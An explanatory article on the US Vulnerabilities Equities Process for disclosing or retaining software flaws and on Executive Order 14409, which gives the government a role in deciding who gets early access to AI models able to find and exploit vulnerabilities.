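# Government stockpiling of software flaws, the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process and control over early access to AI cyber tools

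## Why governments and defenders want different things from the same software flaw

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do things the program's owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. Spies, soldiers and police can use a flaw to get into other people's computers, but officials who protect the country's own computers want the software's maker to fix it. The United States weighs these interests for each flaw through an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter the White House published in 2017. Since 2026 the US government has also helped decide which organisations may use artificial intelligence (AI) models that are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and how soon.

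### From discovery to installed patch

Programmers leave flaws in software by accident, and some go unnoticed for decades. A flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker learns of it, and during that time even careful customers have no fix to install. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security, describes the choice facing someone who finds a flaw. The finder can tell the maker, who writes a correction, called a patch, for customers to install. Or the finder can say nothing and build an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Some finders sell what they found instead, and buyers who want to attack pay much more than the rewards that some software makers offer.

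The Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack of May 2017 went through all of these stages, and its history is unusually well known. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, knew of the flaw and had an exploit for it. While that stayed secret, the agency could get into Windows machines in a way nobody was defending against. Everyone else who ran the same versions of Windows was at risk without knowing it, and Microsoft could not fix a flaw it did not know about. The flaw had not yet harmed them, but it would start to if someone else found it, stole the exploit or caught the exploit in use, because a target can study and copy an exploit sent to it.

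A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen toolkit that appeared to be the NSA's. According to security experts cited by Fortune (2017), the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft and a month before the tools appeared online. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 12 May attackers used the stolen exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded money to unlock them.

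When a spy agency tells a software maker about a flaw, it gives up access the flaw provides, but not all at once. An exploit still works on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The patch also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. An owner who is slow to install it may therefore be in more danger after the release than before.

England's National Health Service (NHS) was slow to patch its computers, even though its own digital agency had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to do so. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was over 19,000. All the infected organisations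 were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and managing their firewalls better would have protected them in either case.

So it is hard to say how much of the damage the secrecy caused. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft from the NSA to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen, and called for a rule requiring governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. It also conceded that many computers were still vulnerable two months after a patch was released. An earlier report from the NSA would have given hospitals more time to patch, but it is unclear whether they would have used it, since hospitals left computers unpatched despite two months of warnings.

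Organisations still install patches slowly, while attackers have become faster. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that organisations take an average of 243 days to patch. Over five years, the typical time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from ten months to about three hours. A government that hacks therefore has an interest in software staying unpatched. Secret flaws are the most valuable to it, but known flaws that people have not yet fixed are also useful.

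### Shared software and the NSA's two missions

In the Second World War, a government could attack one machine and defend another. German forces enciphered their messages with the Enigma machine, and American forces used one called SIGABA. *Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) notes that the two designs had much in common. But they were separate machines, so the Allies could break Enigma without exposing American messages. Since then, according to Buchanan, friendly and hostile states have come to use the same technology.

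A foreign weapons laboratory and a dentist in Ohio may now run the same version of Windows. A Microsoft patch that protects the dentist also protects the laboratory, so an agency that wants to keep its access to the laboratory's computers has to leave the dentist exposed. As Schneier on Security puts it, "Everyone uses the same software, so fixing us means fixing them." If a government writes an operating system that only its own offices use, a foreign agency can exploit flaws in it without leaving people in the agency's own country exposed. But most of the flaws that cause argument are in products sold worldwide.

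The NSA has formal duties on both sides. Its recruitment page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, lists two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Under the first, the agency gives policymakers and military forces intelligence drawn from foreign communications systems, radar and weapons systems. Under the second, it works to "prevent and eradicate threats to U.S. national security systems". The initial focus, according to NSA careers material, is on the companies that supply the military and on the security of weapons. National security systems are mostly military and intelligence networks, so the defensive half of the NSA is not directly responsible for protecting the hospitals, shops and households that a stolen exploit is likely to hit.

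The NSA does not keep defense and offense strictly apart. Its recruitment page lists "combined defense and offense operations" among the things its cybersecurity mission provides, and the mission statement in NSA's *Mission & Values* says the agency enables computer network operations, a term that covers hacking.

US officials call an agency's stake in whether the government discloses a flaw or keeps it secret an "equity." The NSA can have equities on both sides, because its eavesdroppers want to keep using a flaw that its defenders may want fixed if the affected product is on a Pentagon network. A government has a dual role when it exploits flaws and also makes decisions that affect how fast others fix them. The US government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) and now also makes them about access to AI models.

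### Mythos Preview and the order of repair

Finding a serious flaw used to take scarce human skill, which limited how many were found. On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that removed much of this limit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

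Claude Mythos Preview can also exploit flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way of taking over a system remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. The thousand runs that turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this, and the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

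Anthropic therefore held back from a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Early access here means the use of a model with strong cyber abilities before its general release. In Axios' *Scoop* that month, two unnamed sources said that the NSA was also using the model, and one of them said the agency was among the recipients that Anthropic had not announced. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, while other recipients were mostly searching their own systems for flaws.

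The gatekeeper of a restricted model is whoever decides which organisations may use it and when. Anthropic was at first the only gatekeeper, but the US government now has a part in these decisions under Executive Order 14409, with the NSA in a central role.

A place on the list matters because flaws are now found faster than people can fix them, and a company with the model naturally starts with its own products. At launch, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found still had no patch. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

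Software makers without access to the AI tools have to wait for someone else to examine their code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. In an update of 22 May, it estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had so far patched 75. Some had asked the company to slow down. The count of 75 understates what the maintainers eventually fixed, since many of the reports were recent and some projects patch without announcing it. Companies using a weaker, publicly available model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies owning the code they were fixing. The two counts cover flaws of different severity, so they allow only a rough comparison of speed.

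Some equipment may get no such attention for years. Healey expects the first benefits of AI defence to go to a "security one percent" of rich and well-run organisations, and to those protected by the big platforms. He says that protection will largely not extend to medical devices, old hospital hardware, industrial control systems and home routers. Choosing the makers of very widely used software first is sensible because one fix reaches so many people, but attackers get models with similar abilities while others are still waiting their turn.

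Suppose an intelligence agency helps decide the order in which companies get early access to the model, and it holds an exploit for a router used in foreign ministries and American homes. If the router's maker gets the model in the first month, the exploit may be worthless by the third. If the maker gets it a year later, the agency can keep listening for most of another year. This could happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule. The motive would be hard to detect from outside because there may also be good reasons to put the maker further down the list. The same agency also has reasons to hurry, because it wants military suppliers patched and knows that rival services are looking for the same flaws.

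On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced its original programme, Glasswing, with a wider scheme that has three tiers of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Each tier includes the company's most capable models, with fewer of the automatic filters that block hacking requests for other customers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and they still need approval.

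### The right to decide for others

Legitimacy here means the right to decide for others. Bagg and Knight's *Legitimacy* (2014) reduces the problem to "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do". Some writers, following the sociologist Max Weber, call an authority legitimate if people accept it. But people can accept an authority that has no right to their obedience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes bodies that are merely effective from those that have the right to rule.

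An expert can give people reasons to believe something, but expertise doesn't entitle anyone to give orders. The NSA may well understand software flaws better than any other public body, but that alone does not entitle it to decide whose software gets repaired first. Even expertise and legal power together are not enough when the decision-maker has a conflict of interest. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court should not hear the case, even if the judge knows the law thoroughly and was validly appointed.

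Philosophers disagree about what gives an authority the right to decide. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. A software maker mainly has reason to find its flaws before an attacker does. Deferring to a gatekeeper that knows which attacks are coming might help it do that more than lobbying for a place on the access list would, but might help less if the gatekeeper gains from delay. Other philosophers look mainly at how an authority reaches its decisions. An agency that chose well in secret could meet Raz's test but not theirs, because outsiders couldn't see how it had chosen.

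The comparison with a judge who owns shares may also be wrong. A judge must have no stake in the case, but a defence minister's job is to weigh conflicting public interests, and spying on hostile states is one of them. It is therefore an open question whether a government's interest in unpatched software disqualifies it from choosing who gets the models that find and fix flaws, or is one of the interests it should weigh.

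## How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides

Under the VEP, a US agency that finds a zero-day is supposed to report it to other agencies, and those with a stake in it reply. If the agencies cannot agree on whether to tell the software's maker, the Equities Review Board (ERB), made up of agency representatives, decides. The process dates from 2010, and most of its rules have been public since 2017.

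### From secret policy to public charter

The idea for the process came from a 2008 cybersecurity directive in which President George W. Bush called for a joint plan to defend US information systems. The officials who worked on the plan recommended a common procedure for newly found flaws. A working group under the Director of National Intelligence took up the recommendation in 2008 and 2009, according to *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a history by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

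The resulting policy took effect in February 2010 and was secret. Outsiders first read it five years later, with many passages blacked out, as the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015). Several agencies already had their own procedures, but none covered the whole government. The policy created the ERB, had it decide by majority vote when members could not agree, and allowed appeals. The Information Assurance Directorate, the defensive side of the NSA, became the secretariat and was required to stay neutral regardless of the NSA's own interests in a case. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before the policy took effect, although the drafters expected them to volunteer any that looked especially dangerous.

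For three years the agencies largely failed to use the process for new flaws either, according to Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, but only internally. The National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on security policy, had no robust process for involving other agencies. In December 2013 a review group appointed by Obama recommended disclosing flaws unless there was a clear national security need to keep them.

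The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The intelligence director's office denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014) reported the NSC's position that officials should withhold a flaw only for a clear national security or law enforcement need.

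Two weeks later Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, published nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret for a time. He asked how widely Americans used the product, how much harm a hostile state or a criminal group could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. He also asked how badly the government needed the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. Other questions were whether agencies could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it, how likely someone else was to find it, and whether a fix was possible. Daniel described the process as biased towards disclosure but conceded that there were "no hard and fast rules", and his list did not commit an agency to any particular answer.

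The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the policy and obtained a redacted copy in September 2015. The White House released the present charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained the release in a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in full in *Document*. Joyce wrote that recent incidents "of global impact" had increased interest in running the process so that it could withstand public scrutiny. The public would now know which agencies sat on the board and what kinds of flaws it reviewed.

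The new charter also changed the stated aim. In 2010 the aim was to serve the government's missions, from cybersecurity to military operations. The 2017 text puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first and calls for disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. That puts the burden of argument on whoever wants secrecy, but the voting rule does not reflect this, since a simple majority is enough either to keep a flaw secret or to disclose it.

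### Which flaws go in

A flaw must enter the process if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government found it after 16 February 2010, when the first policy took effect. Flaws found earlier remain exempt, though agencies may submit them voluntarily. A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it or a public source describes it.

A flaw does not have to go through the process if its maker already knows about it, even if the maker has not yet fixed it or most customers have not installed the patch. An agency may exploit such a flaw without asking the board. Because organisations are slow to install patches, a good deal of government hacking falls outside the VEP.

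The rules apply to every federal agency and its contractors, and to hardware as well as software. They cover commercial products, open-source code and the control systems that run factories and power stations. They do not cover mistakes in how an owner has set up a device, the misuse of a feature that works as designed, or the discovery that a product never had any security. An agency that finds a flaw in a cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which takes over responsibility for the flaw and for submitting it to the process.

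### Who sits on the board

The ERB has ten standing members, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) gives the same count. Each member speaks for the head of a department or agency. The charter's list also names some units that the larger departments must include.

| Seat | Units named in the charter | Main interest in a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency | None | Spying |
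| Director of National Intelligence | The centre that protects intelligence networks | Spying, with some defence |
| Defense | NSA (both its eavesdropping and its defensive side), Cyber Command, Cyber Crime Center | Spying and military hacking, with defence of military networks |
| Justice | FBI, National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Criminal and counterintelligence investigations |
| Homeland Security | National cybersecurity centre, Secret Service | Defence of civilian networks, with some policing |
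| Treasury | None | Banks and financial markets |
| Energy | None | Power grid and nuclear sites |
| Commerce | None | Industry and technical standards |
| State | None | Relations with other countries |
| Office of Management and Budget | None | Running of the civilian government |

Four members hack or depend heavily on hacking. Homeland Security is the only member whose main job in this field is defending other people's computers. The other five have mixed or indirect interests. Treasury, for instance, wants safe banks but also uses intelligence to track money for sanctions.

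If all ten members vote, a majority is six. If the four hacking members vote together to keep a flaw, they need two more votes, while disclosure needs all six of the other members. This seems to tilt the board towards secrecy if the four act as a bloc, but they may not. The NSA has to defend military networks, and Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker. Treasury or State, on the other hand, may usually defer to the intelligence agencies on technical matters. The government does not publish the votes, and we cannot tell from the seat count how the members behave.

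The NSA has no seat of its own on the board. Its eavesdroppers and its defenders are both part of the Department of Defense, as is Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking. If the department has one vote, as it did under the 2010 policy, the two halves of the NSA have to settle their differences before the board meets or let the department settle them. A strong objection from the defenders might therefore never become a vote for disclosure.

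Other agencies may join a case if they can show a stake in it. The health department, for example, would have an obvious stake in a flaw in an insulin pump, but it is not a standing member, so it would first have to learn of the case. Software makers and members of the public are not included in the process. Zero Day reports that civil liberties groups objected to this exclusion when they read the 2010 policy. The 2017 charter did not change it.

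The NSA's larger role is as executive secretariat. It receives submissions, notifies the other agencies, collects their replies, arranges discussions and keeps the records. The 2010 policy allowed this job to move to another core agency after a yearly review, but in 2017 the White House left it with the NSA. As secretariat, the NSA does not decide cases, and it has little opportunity to hide a submission because it must tell all the member agencies about it at once. But it learns about every flaw that any agency submits, including flaws it might not otherwise have known about from agencies that have nothing to do with spying.

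### What the members weigh

Annex B of the charter lists the questions members should consider, in the four groups Joyce named: defence, operations (intelligence, law enforcement and military use), commerce and international partnerships. The defence group is by far the longest.

Members first consider where people use the product, how widely they use it, and how many versions have the flaw. They then consider what access an attacker would need, whether the flaw can do harm by itself or only in combination with others, and how likely hostile hackers are to find or obtain it. They look at how much users depend on the product's security and what an attacker would gain. They also ask whether owners could protect themselves by changing a setting, whether the maker would produce a patch that worked, how many owners would install it, and how many machines would stay unpatched for more than a year.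 They consider whether defenders could detect an attack that used the flaw.

On the operational side, members ask how useful the flaw has been to spies, soldiers or police, and how useful it might be later. They also ask whether it works against high-priority targets, whether they could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would expose an intelligence source or method. Two further questions cover how much it would damage the government's relations with companies and with other countries if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

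Suppose the NSA finds a flaw that lets an attacker anywhere on the internet take over a router model used in several foreign ministries and two million American homes. The answers to most of the defensive questions favor disclosure, since the product is common, the attack needs no special access, and families have no other protection. The answers to the operational questions favor keeping the flaw secret if the NSA has no other way into those ministries' networks.

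The questions about patching are harder to assign to one side. Hardly anyone updates a home router, so most of the two million homes would still be open to attack after the maker issued a patch. One question in Annex B is whether enough people would install the patch to outweigh what attackers would learn from it. In this case an NSA official could argue in good faith that secrecy is safer for the families too. The argument would also suit the NSA, and it is strongest for the products whose owners are least able to protect themselves. It gets weaker the more likely someone else is to find the flaw, because then the families are exposed even if the government stays silent.

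Annex B gives no weights for any of these considerations. Members should use rational and objective methods and take account of how common the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is, but the charter has no formula for turning these into a decision. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft has trouble measuring such risks, because it cannot easily tell who has built its code into medical devices or bank machines. Two boards could consider the same questions about the same router and reach opposite results without breaking a rule.

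The board can also choose something between telling the maker everything and telling nobody. It can send certain organisations advice on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how the government uses the flaw, or warn US and allied government bodies at a classified level. It can also inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. In the router case, the board might let the NSA use the flaw only against the ministries while it quietly warned federal offices to replace that model. This compromise would not help the two million homes, because a warning protects only those who receive it, whereas a patch is available to every customer.

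### The timetable

When an agency decides that a flaw meets the entry test, it must notify the secretariat "as soon as is practicable", with a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members. Agencies that claim a stake have five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If one disagrees, experts from the agencies concerned hold talks within seven business days and try to reach consensus. If they fail, they send the board a set of options.

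The board normally meets once a month but can meet sooner if a case is urgent. Its members try to reach consensus and vote if they cannot. Their decision is preliminary, and becomes final if no agency with a stake contests it within five business days. A contested case goes up through the NSC's ordinary system for settling disputes between departments. If the final decision is to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it tells the maker, or asks another agency to do so, within seven business days where possible.

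The table below follows the invented router flaw through these stages in two cases, both starting on Monday 1 March 2027. In the first, the NSA recommends disclosure and everyone agrees. This case assumes that the board accepts a unanimous recommendation without waiting for a meeting, a shortcut that the 2010 policy allowed it to set up for disclosures. In the second, the NSA wants to keep the flaw secret, Homeland Security objects, the board votes six to four for disclosure, and the Department of Defense appeals. The dates of the board meeting and the appeal ruling are guesses because the charter doesn't set either.

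| Stage | Time allowed | All agree | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA submits the flaw | No fixed limit | 1 March | 1 March |
| Secretariat notifies members | 1 business day | 2 March | 2 March |
| Agencies with a stake reply | 5 business days | 9 March | 9 March |
| Experts hold talks | 7 business days | Not needed | 18 March |
| Board decides | No fixed limit | 9 March | 31 March |
| Losing agency appeals | 5 business days | No appeal | 7 April |
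| NSC process settles the appeal | No fixed limit | No appeal | 7 June |
| Agency tells the maker | 7 business days where possible | 18 March | 16 June |

If the agencies reach consensus, the maker learns of the flaw after two and a half weeks. In the contested case it takes about fifteen weeks, even though the side that wanted disclosure won the vote. The appeal could have lasted a year without breaching any deadline.

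The process sets fixed time limits for steps that are mostly paperwork, but not for the stages where an agency could delay. An agency may study a flaw for weeks before concluding that it meets the entry test, and outsiders would find it hard to tell thorough testing from stalling. The board is supposed to decide quickly but has no deadline. The maker has no deadline for fixing the flaw either. The agency that disclosed the flaw is supposed to check on the maker's progress. If the maker refuses to fix the flaw or moves too slowly, the agency reports this to the secretariat, and the government may take other steps to reduce the risk.

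The software's maker is not told about a flaw while an appeal is pending, whether an agency is appealing against disclosure or Homeland Security is appealing against a decision to keep the flaw secret. The delay helps the side that wants secrecy, so an agency with a valuable exploit has some reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. However, an appeal takes up the time of senior officials, who may be annoyed by a weak case. How often agencies appeal is not public.

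### Retained flaws and flaws under attack

If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until it chooses to disclose the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. Ten of the flaws the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023 were cases from earlier years that it had reconsidered, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*.

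A year is a long time to leave a router open to attack from the internet, so the charter has a faster procedure for emergencies. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw, it must notify the secretariat, and the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw, the shortest decision deadline in the process. They can still decide against disclosure, and the procedure only works if somebody notices the attack. Daniel's fourth question in 2014 was whether the government would know if someone else were using the flaw. For a home router, it often would not, because few households keep records that an investigator could examine.

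The rules also let agencies act at once to protect their networks and warn organisations under attack, even while the board is still discussing whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw.

### Flaws that never reach the board

Some flaws that meet the entry test are exempt from review. An agency may have learned of a flaw from a foreign government, or bought it from a private seller, under an agreement that forbids sharing it. The charter accepts that such agreements can limit disclosure. The charter also exempts flaws connected with certain sensitive operations. Annex C details both categories but is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the exemptions are.

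The exemption for purchased flaws is the more troubling of the two, because an agency can trigger it through the contract it signs. Zero Day explains that a seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when the sale is not exclusive and the seller hopes to find other customers for the same flaw. The government then has good reason to think that other people already have the flaw or soon will. That would be an argument for disclosure under both Daniel's questions and Annex B, yet the board does not get to consider the flaw. The agencies would presumably answer that if a purchase led to a patch, sellers would stop dealing with them and would take their flaws to other buyers, not to the maker.

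As a check on these exemptions, each agency has to keep a list of its exempt flaws and report them to the chair of the board, and all the members learn how many each agency has. A member could object if the number rose, but it would know nothing else about the flaws. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that publishes federal statutes, the law also has the Director of National Intelligence send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every year with the number of flaws excluded from review in each category.

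Another exemption covers flaws that government security researchers and teams that respond to break-ins mean to report to the maker straight away, since a review by the board would only slow down the repair. Reports that outside researchers send to agencies about the government's own systems also bypass the VEP, as Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* explains. Agencies handle them under separate policies that protect well-meaning researchers from punishment for hacking.

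The entry test does not depend on how an agency found a flaw, so a zero-day that an AI model finds for the NSA should go through the process like any other. The agency's purpose may matter more than the tool it uses. A team that runs a model on its own department's software to get flaws fixed can probably use the exemption for rapid disclosure. If the team uses the model to look for ways into foreign networks, it has to submit what it finds, unless a partner agreement or a sensitive operation excludes the flaw from review. Flaws that an AI company finds for itself and reports to the software's maker do not enter the VEP.

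### The process in 2026

The charter still appears to be in force. Healey and Daniel, writing in September 2026, treat the VEP as the process by which the United States retains flaws, and they argue that it has to change because so many flaws are being found with AI. One reason may be the timetable. Up to ten members must check within five business days whether each submission affects their own operations, and any dispute the experts cannot settle goes to a board that normally meets monthly. The same officials may be able to handle dozens of flaws a year this way, but probably not thousands.

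The law requiring yearly reports to Congress was also still in force in April 2026. This does not show that the process is unchanged, because the law requires the government to report on the process but does not set its rules. Membership, deadlines, criteria and voting are set by policy, which a president can change without Congress. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it chooses which flaws to submit must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days, but not the public. The White House could therefore have changed parts of the process since 2017 without outsiders knowing.

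The White House does not appear to have announced who the VEP director is now. The charter gives the job, which is to make sure that agencies carry out the policy, to the president's special assistant and cybersecurity coordinator on the NSC staff "or an equivalent successor". Joyce held that post in 2017, and the White House abolished it the following year. The closest equivalent in President Trump's second term is the NSC's senior director for cyber. Alexei Bulazel was both senior director and special assistant to the president, according to Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking* (2025), and was still senior director that September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US can focus on both offensive and defensive cyber* (2025). Bulazel's role in the process is inferred from the job title. Bulazel wanted the United States to hack its adversaries more readily but said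 that this should not come at the expense of defence.

The other candidate is the national cyber director, who runs a separate White House office that did not exist when the charter came out. Sean Cairncross left that post in November 2026. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling it while Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, seeks Senate confirmation. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) cites a senior official as saying that Clayton intends to stay only until the Senate confirms Davies. If the White House does regard the national cyber director as the coordinator's successor, the head of the intelligence agencies is for now also responsible for making sure those agencies follow the disclosure rules, and his intelligence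 office has one of the ten votes.

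## How the US government helps choose who gets AI cyber models first

The VEP reviews flaws one at a time, after a government agency has found them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers AI models that can find thousands of flaws. Under the order, a developer can have the government test a new model, let agencies use it before other outsiders, and then choose jointly with the government which organisations get it next. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration later named Gold Eagle. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the VEP.

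### From a new model to its first users

Trump gave three departments 60 days to work out the details of early access: the Treasury, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends civilian government networks and advises private companies on defending theirs.

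A developer starts by asking whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities pass a threshold the government has set. Officials run the model through a benchmark, a standard set of tests. The tests and the threshold are classified. The NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials, none of whom has a vote. The NSA has a much stronger position here than in the VEP, where it has no seat of its own.

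The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will pass the threshold, because the criteria are secret. Agencies may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous on this point, because the three departments develop the tests together and the "determination" left to the NSA director could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both.

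If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners, does not limit their number and does not specify which agency makes the choice for the government. So the NSA director's formal power is over which models are covered. The NSA helped design the selection process, but its role in choosing partners is not public.

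Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on 1 May 2027. The government can have it from 1 April, 30 days earlier. A router maker that is a trusted partner can start checking its own code in May, while a competitor that isn't has to wait for the general release, which might come in June or a year later. The order limits the government's head start over the partners but not the partners' head start over everyone else, which could matter far more to the competitor.

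Thirty days is still a long time to have such a model, since Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review period is meant to give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. An agency could in principle spend the month looking for flaws in other people's software. The order subjects access to "appropriate" requirements on use and confidentiality, so the detailed rules may forbid this, but they are not public. Any zero-day the NSA found this way would normally go to the VEP, where a contested case can easily last longer than 30 days. By then the trusted partners would also have the model and might find the same flaw.

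Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt comply with the law and government policy, which presumably includes the VEP. The memorandum also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology. The NSA therefore examines these models, is likely to use them, and advises the companies that make them on security.

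### What is voluntary and what is not

A developer does not have to submit a model, and the order has no penalty for refusing. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read to authorize any compulsory licence, clearance or permit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement by this order anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it and Congress had not passed a new one. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out.

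A developer that takes part gives up some control. The NSA director decides whether its model is covered, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The developer does keep a say in who the partners are. A hospital or router maker that wants early access has no such say, and the order gives it no way to apply or to contest a refusal.

The government also has compulsory powers outside the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of them to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them for some weeks. The legal basis was doubtful, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that applying the export rules to a model in this way strains them. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model has to consider what happened to Anthropic, however the courts might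 have ruled.

Critics on the left and right say the scheme is effectively licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it voluntary "in name only" and asks Congress to set clear rules, with court review. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had reached much the same view by late June. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

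The same dispute extends to the choice of partners. In July CNBC reported, citing one unnamed person, that companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into a model's launch, and that Gold Eagle would give it. Quartz (2026) noted that this would put existing programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing in doubt. If the report is right, the government can veto a choice that the order describes as a collaboration. Gold Eagle would also both collect unpatched flaws and decide who gets the tools for finding more. The order does not give Gold Eagle this role, and the White House has not confirmed that the office has it.

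### The framework that the White House has not published

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the detailed framework had been finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that these included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Three people told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that the White House does not plan to release the text, and the order does not require it to. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

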